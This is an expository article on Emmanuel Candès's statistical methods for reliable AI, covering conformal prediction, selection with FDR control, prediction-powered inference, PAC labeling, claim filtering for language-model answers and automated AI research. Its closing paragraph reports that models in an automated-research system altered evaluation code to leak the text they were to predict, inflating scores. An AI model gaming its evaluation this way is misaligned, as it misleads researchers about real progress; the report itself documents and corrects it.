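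Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful distribution-free method can guarantee this for every individual. When features vary continuously, the calibration data almost never contain a student with exactly the same features. Without further assumptions, grades might be distributed quite differently at that point, so the ranges would need infinite expected width to allow for every possibility.

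In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, 90 percent coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude way to achieve this is to use ranges with 99 percent coverage overall. Even if all the errors fall in one such group, they affect at most 10 percent of its members. But these ranges can be very wide. Barber and colleagues proved that, with continuous features, no distribution-free method can do essentially better, because the guarantee must hold even for groups with arbitrarily strange definitions. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), Candès and Dhruv Medarametla proved a similar limit for inference on the conditional median.

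Much more is possible if the user names the groups in advance. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, begin by rewriting conditional coverage as a list of averages. Let C be 1 if the range contains the truth and 0 if it does not. Exact conditional coverage of 90 percent then means that

average of f(X) · (C − 0.9) = 0

for every function f of the features X. If f is 1 for everyone, this is marginal coverage. If f is 1 for group B and 0 for everyone else, it is coverage within group B. Gibbs and colleagues require the equation to hold only for a chosen set of functions. In place of a single cutoff for the errors, they fit one that varies with the features.

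Separate calibration for each group already worked when the groups did not overlap. The new method also handles overlapping groups, such as women and first-generation students. Coverage in each group is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · share of the population in the group).

With 999 calibration students and two groups, coverage for a group that makes up 20 percent of students is between 90 and 91 percent. With 20 groups, the upper limit for that group rises to 100 percent, so the formula no longer rules out needlessly wide ranges. A randomized version of the method achieves exactly 90 percent coverage in every group. Exact coverage is impossible for very rich sets of functions, so the method instead estimates how far coverage will be from the target.

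### When the data change

The rank argument fails if new cases differ systematically from the calibration data. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Aaditya Ramdas showed how to correct for this when only the mix of cases changes. Suppose group B's share of applicants rises from 20 to 40 percent. Each calibration student from group B then gets a weight of 40/20 = 2, and each student from group A a weight of 60/80 = 0.75. The university chooses its cutoff from the weighted errors. This restores the guarantee if the relationship between features and grades stays the same and the weights are known or very accurately estimated.

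Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with changes of any kind, in settings where predictions come one after another and each true outcome is known before the next prediction. After each outcome, they adjust the error rate that they use to set the range:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · (α − err(t))

Here α is the target error rate, α(t) is the rate used at step t, and err(t) is 1 if the range missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With a target of 10 percent and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises α(t) by 0.0005. One miss cancels nine hits, so α(t) can stay steady only if about one range in ten misses.

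Since α(t) can never drift far outside the interval from 0 to 1, the average error rate has to approach the target. After T steps, the two differ by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (T · γ).

If α(1) is also 10 percent, the bound is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 points after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of outcomes, however they are generated.

The guarantee holds only over the long run. Errors can cluster in the worst week of a crisis, and once α(t) falls below zero the method outputs an infinite range, which counts as a hit but is useless. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calls the guarantee weaker than those that rely on exchangeability. The method is also better suited to daily forecasts than to predicting college grades, which take years to arrive.

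Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. A version with a fixed error rate strayed far from 90 percent coverage for some of them and failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage, measured over two-year windows, varied no more than expected from chance.

### Choosing the best candidates

Even valid ranges can mislead someone who acts only on the most promising ones. A drug company may have hundreds of millions of compounds, too many to test in the laboratory, so it uses a model to predict which will bind to a disease target. It could compute a conformal range for each compound and select those whose whole range lies above the required activity. In an example from *What Statistics and AI Offer Each Other?*, Candès's (2025) slides for an engineering conference, the ranges had a nominal error rate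 of 1 percent, but more than 30 percent of the selected compounds were errors.

Suppose the ranges for 100 of 10,000 compounds are wrong. If only 250 compounds make the shortlist because their ranges lie entirely above the threshold, and 80 of those ranges are wrong, 32 percent of the shortlist is inactive. The 1 percent error rate is correct for the whole library, but the shortlist suffers from the winner's curse because selection favors compounds whose activity the model overestimates.

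Ying Jin and Candès, in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022), control the FDR of the shortlist instead. Suppose a compound needs an activity of 5 and the model predicts 8. The compound is inactive only if the model overestimated its activity by at least 3. If the model overestimated 9 of 999 calibration compounds by more than 3, the conformal p-value is at most (9 + 1)/1,000, or 1 percent, and a p-value this small is evidence that the compound is active.

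The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then turns the p-values into a shortlist. With m compounds and a target FDR of q, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most q·k/m, and selects the compounds with the k smallest p-values. If it selects 300 out of 10,000 with a target of 10 percent, the cutoff is 0.003. At a fixed cutoff of 0.003, at most 10,000 × 0.003 = 30 inactive compounds would pass on average, which is 10 percent of 300. A full proof must also handle a cutoff that depends on the data and p-values that all share the same calibration compounds.

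*Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) argues that conformal p-values tend to be too cautious, so a procedure that controls errors in this way may find few of the active compounds, and proposes a more powerful alternative. Giving a range for each selected compound requires a further adjustment, which *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops.

Drug screening also involves distribution shift, because chemists choose which compounds to test and often prefer certain structures. Jin and Candès extended their method to this case in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023), which appeared in Biometrika in 2026. They weight the calibration compounds to resemble the untested ones, much as the university would reweight its students, and modify the selection step because the weights change how the p-values depend on one another.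 The p-values are valid if the weights are known, but researchers usually have to estimate the weights. In his slides, Candès suggests choosing the most even weights that make the average features of the tested compounds nearly match those of the untested ones.

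## What Candès says and does about reliable AI

Candès's public statements about AI mostly concern how to use systems that nobody fully understands. In a Quanta Magazine interview a few months before the November 2024 US election, he said that his group treats the output of black boxes as "statistical objects". He agreed when his host, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, remarked that "the black box can stay black". He added that the older tools still apply. For example, one can ask how surprising a black box's prediction is, just as one does with a p-value for an experimental result. According to an undated podcast summary from Stanford Engineering, *How to increase certainty in predictive modeling*, he thinks good models should offer a high degree of certainty where it matters rather than try to be right every time.

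Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, argues that there may be no alternative to studying language models statistically. The models have billions of interacting parameters, and quite different designs work about equally well, so Su doubts that anyone will derive their behavior from first principles. He compares them to the brain, which researchers study with statistics because they do not know the mechanism. Candès's approach doesn't depend on this forecast, because an error rate measured from a model's outputs remains valid even if someone later works out how the model produces them.

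By late 2025 Candès was making a broader claim, that careful thought about AI's inputs (training data) and outputs (predictions, labels and text) yields "more powerful, safer AI". This is the thesis of his talk *What Statistics and AI Offer Each Other?*, which he gave at the Asilomar engineering conference on October 27 and at Princeton on November 17. The Princeton announcement, Lawrence's *Next Week's S.S. Wilks Memorial Seminar in Statistics* (2025), lists some of the questions he meant to answer, such as whether the drug that AI ranks first will succeed in a clinical trial, and how anyone can know that AI automated a task correctly. "Safer" has a fairly narrow meaning here. Examples in his slides include a shortlist of drugs of which 90 percent are active and a set of language-model outputs of which 90 percent are trustworthy. He does not discuss catastrophic risk, loss of control over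 AI, or regulation in either the interview or the slides.

### Inductive reasoning and election night

In the 2024 interview, Candès said it was no coincidence that the reproducibility crisis arrived just as scientists gained enormous datasets and models with billions of adjustable parameters. He also worried that schools teach students which statistical formula to apply, when they should teach inductive reasoning, the ability to generalize from particular observations. He considers it distinct from mathematical and physical reasoning, and said he first encountered it as a graduate student at Stanford. His example was a naturalist who spent a year in Malaysia recording how many butterfly species he had seen once, twice, three times and so on. Back in England, the naturalist asked the statistician R.A. Fisher how many new species he would see if he returned for six months. "The answer is not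 in the question," Candès said, and he doubted that deep learning would help much. The counts still offer some evidence, since many species seen only once suggest that many more remain unseen. Laboratory scientists face the same problem when they estimate how many types of cancer cell they have yet to find.

The Washington Post's election-night forecasts apply this kind of reasoning to votes that have been cast but not yet counted. The newspaper's data scientists and Stanford students did the work, building on methods Candès had helped develop, and he called himself a messenger for it. As counties report, the team fits a fairly simple model to predict results in the others from their previous vote, education levels, and whether they are urban or rural. The team then calibrates the predictions, adds them up by state, and publishes a range of possible outcomes that narrows as the count proceeds.

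Counties that report early are not a random sample of all counties, so the simple argument for conformal prediction does not directly apply. That makes back-testing important. The team runs the model on an earlier election, such as 2020, and checks whether its ranges contain the true votes as often as they should. Candès praised the Post for showing its readers the uncertainty as well as a best guess.

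### Predictions in place of data

Researchers increasingly use AI predictions to fill in missing measurements. Candès told Quanta Magazine that it is wrong to average such predictions as if they were real data, because the model's bias carries over into the result. But experts can measure that bias by checking a random sample of the predictions.

This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. Candès explains it with deforestation in the Amazon. There are N satellite images, an AI model estimates the forest loss in each, and experts label a random n of them. The estimate of the overall rate is

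(average prediction over all N images) − (average of prediction minus truth over the n labeled images).

Suppose the model's average over a million images is 12 percent. Experts check 400 images and find that the model's figures are 2 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 10 percent.

The correction can make the estimate more precise. With expert labels alone, its variance is Var(Y)/n, where Y is the true value for an image. With the correction, it is about Var(Y − f)/n, where f is the prediction, provided N is much larger than n. If true values vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 20 points, 400 labels alone give a standard error of 1 point. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same 400 labels give a standard error of 0.25 points, which would take 6,400 labels without the model. A bad model does not bias the result, but if its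 errors vary more than the true values do, the estimate is less precise than one based on the labels alone.

Zrnic and Candès, in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), also choose which images the experts see. They select each image with probability proportional to the model's uncertainty about it. For a yes-or-no question, that uncertainty is twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for "yes". An image with p = 0.6 has an uncertainty of 0.8 and one with p = 0.99 has an uncertainty of 0.02, so experts are 40 times as likely to check the first.

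Checking some images more often than others would distort the measured bias if every error counted equally, so the method divides each error by its image's chance of being checked. An image with a 10 percent chance is checked a tenth as often as one that is always checked, but its error counts ten times as much, and the two effects cancel on average. The method remains unbiased even if the model is confidently wrong, but the rare checks of those cases then carry very large weights and make the estimate noisy.

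### Labels with a limited error rate

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes PAC labeling, a method for cases where the goal is a correctly labeled dataset and not just an average. It splits the labeling between a model and human experts. The user chooses the largest acceptable share of wrong labels and the probability with which the dataset must stay within that limit.

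Suppose a user has 10,000 photographs to label and will accept errors in 5 percent of them, or 500 wrong labels. The method sorts the photographs by the model's uncertainty, and experts label a small random sample to estimate how often the model errs at each level of uncertainty. The method then accepts the model's labels, starting with those it is most certain about, until the estimated number of errors plus a safety margin would exceed 500. Experts label the rest.

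The number of errors can only grow as the method accepts more of the model's labels, so there is a single point at which the errors pass 500. The method accepts too many labels only if its estimate at that point, including the margin, is too low. If the margin is set so that this happens at most 5 percent of the time, the whole dataset meets the target with at least 95 percent probability. The proof requires no assumptions about where the photographs came from or how good the model is.

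In his 2025 slides, Candès reports results for a target of 5 percent errors with 95 percent probability. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, labeled the two ImageNet photo collections, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled the three sets of texts.

| Dataset | Expert labels saved | Error with PAC labeling | Error with the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60% | 4.7% | 21.7% |
| ImageNet v2 | 39% | 4.7% | 35.3% |
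| Stance on global warming | 28% | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| Misinformation | 18% | 3.8% | 18.6% |
| Media bias | 14% | 4.1% | 37.7% |

The model was most accurate on the misinformation texts, yet the method saved few labels there. Savings depend on how well the model's uncertainty scores identify the answers likely to be wrong. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is always wrong on one group of items but gives them low uncertainty scores, and always right on another but gives them high scores. Experts would then label the whole second group even though the model had already labeled it correctly. To fix this, Candès and colleagues correct the uncertainty scores separately for each group, using a small set of expert labels.

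The guarantee covers the dataset as a whole, so most of the permitted errors could fall in one rare category. It also assumes that the expert's label is correct, which is more reasonable for a photograph of a dog than for the political slant of an article.

### Removing doubtful claims from text

Candès's slides include a diagram of an investment firm that uses AI to turn legal documents into compliance rules. He asks how the firm can know that the conversion contains no errors. Free text is harder to check than a number or a label, because one answer can contain many claims, some true and some false.

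In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to this problem. Their method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those below a cutoff. Given 99 answers whose claims have already been checked, for example, the method records the highest score of any false claim in each answer and uses the 90th smallest of these 99 values as the cutoff. A new answer of the same kind then has at least a 90 percent chance of containing no false claims after the deletions.

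Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found two faults in this filter. Its 90 percent guarantee is an average over all questions, so the filter can do much worse on obscure subjects. It also deletes too much. When they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, the filter had to remove nearly the whole answer to meet the 90 percent guarantee.

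Their first change lets the cutoff vary with the question, using the method for conditional coverage that Gibbs, Cherian and Candès had developed a year earlier. The second is to learn a better confidence score by combining four existing ones so that the filter keeps as many claims as possible. On medical questions, with the guarantee still at 90 percent, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24 to 39 percent.

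The third change is to lower the guarantee when necessary. The method picks a level for each question, aiming to keep at least 70 percent of the claims, and reports that level to the user. The shingles answer keeps almost all of its claims, with a stated 63 percent chance that none of them are false. Most stated levels were between 50 and 85 percent, and they matched the actual rates well. For example, among answers with a stated level of 70 to 80 percent, between 70 and 80 percent had no false claims.

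A reader of the shingles answer now knows that it has more than a one-in-three chance of containing an error, but not where the error would be. This is honest, but many patients would want something better. A claim counted as false if GPT-3.5-Turbo judged that it did not agree with a reference answer, and for most questions another language model had written that reference. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with the references, which is a weaker standard than medical truth.

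The team also tested the filter on short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. The scores were less informative there, so the team allowed the filter to leave in up to three false claims. The error rate of Mohri and Hashimoto's version varied with how often people viewed the person's page. The new version kept its error rate steady across all levels of popularity by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

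Cherian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on new questions resembling the calibration questions, and they may stop doing so as users change what they ask. If the scores are a poor guide to which claims are true, the filter has to delete nearly everything or offer only a very weak guarantee.

### Objections to filtering

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues objected in June 2026, in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, that deleting sentences can ruin an answer even if every remaining sentence is true. A proof without its third step is useless, and if another language model smooths over the gap, it may make something up.

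They choose among whole answers instead. The model writes 20 answers to a question, and a second model scores each claim on the assumption that the earlier claims in that answer are correct. An answer's overall score is the product of its claim scores. The method draws at random from the answers that score above a calibrated cutoff and "I don't know", which is always an option.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared the new method with Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, and both met their targets for factual accuracy. On 500 mathematics problems, the filter left very many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60 percent. As the target rose, a larger share of the solutions the new method gave were complete. On biographies, the new method's answers were more helpful when it gave them, but it declined to answer more often. When refusals were counted, a language model acting as judge preferred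 the filter. They did not test the version by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, which would delete less but could still delete a step that later steps depend on.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (July 2026) attributes the problem to how success is defined. Filtering treats each claim as true or false on its own, which may suit lists of facts such as biographies, but not scientific reasoning. The paper proposes that each claim must also follow from the question, the claims before it and established principles.

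Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) raise a wider objection in *Beyond Quantification*, that a percentage is sometimes the wrong kind of answer. They describe a physician whose patient keeps returning with vague, changing complaints that might be signs of domestic abuse. The physician has to decide whether to ask directly, given the risks of disclosure, and what to write in the record. More data would not settle these questions, because they depend on values and interpretations on which competent people can differ. The paper lists conformal prediction among the techniques that do not address this kind of uncertainty. Delacroix and colleagues want professional communities to decide together how AI systems should express it.

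They grant that some clinical uncertainty is measurable, such as the probability of a bacterial infection given the symptoms and test results. This suggests a partial reply, since all of Candès's methods need cases with known answers for calibration and guarantee nothing where no agreed answer exists. But a system that displays only percentages may draw attention away from everything else. In Flynn's interview *Beyond Quantification* (2026), Delacroix warned that such designs risk "systematically undermining" the ethical and contextual kinds of uncertainty.

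Delacroix and colleagues also point out that the statistics describe groups rather than the individual patient a physician treats. The impossibility theorems on conditional coverage support this point, and guarantees for groups named in advance only partly solve the problem.

### Training data and the "scaling wall"

The other half of Candès's 2025 argument is about data. On one slide, he describes a "scaling wall," where more data made AI more powerful until 2025, but the leading models have now exhausted the text on the internet. He proposes using existing data more effectively.

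He has worked on two ways of getting more out of limited training data. One, synthetic continued pretraining, teaches a model the contents of a few specialized documents. Training directly on the documents does little, and in one test it lowered a small Llama model's accuracy on questions about them from 39.5 to 38.2 percent. The team's EntiGraph procedure first lists the things a document mentions, such as fluoride and enamel in an article about dentistry. It then has a language model write about how they are related in that document. The target model is trained on the resulting text, which presents the same knowledge from many angles.

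Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining applies a similar idea to the whole training collection. It finds pairs of related documents, trains a model to write one from the other, and uses that model to generate new documents from the existing ones. Training on the real and synthetic text together gave about 40 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much data would have brought.

The slides also include an article that the model wrote from a forum post asking about coffeehouses in San Diego. The article states that almost half of the city's coffee shops are on one avenue, which nothing in the post shown beside it supports. Such text may teach a model how topics connect, but it also adds invented facts to the training data, so it contributes more obviously to making models "more powerful" than to making them "safer".

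In the s1 project, from February 2025, Candès and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere trained an existing model on only 1,000 questions, selected for difficulty, diversity and quality, with worked solutions from a Google reasoning model. They controlled the length of the model's reasoning by cutting it short, or by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to end, which often made the model recheck and correct its work. On competition mathematics, s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by up to 27 percent, and the longer reasoning raised its score on one contest from 50 to 57 percent. The 1,000 examples were enough only because two large companies had already done the expensive training.

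### Automating AI research

In January 2026, Candès and his Stanford colleagues turned to AI systems that do AI research. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), they built a system in which a language model proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and received the results. In each round, the model combined ideas that had worked and proposed new ones.

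| Task | Starting point | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to solve mathematics problems (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Train a small language model to a set standard (time) | 35.9 min | 19.7 min | 2.1 min |

Students in a Stanford course produced the human result on the first task, and the human result on the second came from a public competition. The 69.4 percent is the best score among about 500 ideas, measured on the same problems that guided the search, so some of the lead may be due to the winner's curse that Candès warns about in drug screening. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas work on other data or larger models.

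Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the 69.4 percent solution early and then stopped improving, and GPT-5 also leveled off. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas over ten rounds. The team also tried training a model to propose better ideas, using the experimental results as the reward. The average idea improved but the best did not, because the model learned to favor safe ideas. By the end, 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of the same two simple changes.

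During early development, models several times changed the code so that it leaked the text they were supposed to predict, which produced good scores without improving the method. In response, the team fixed the evaluation settings and checked predictions one word fragment at a time.
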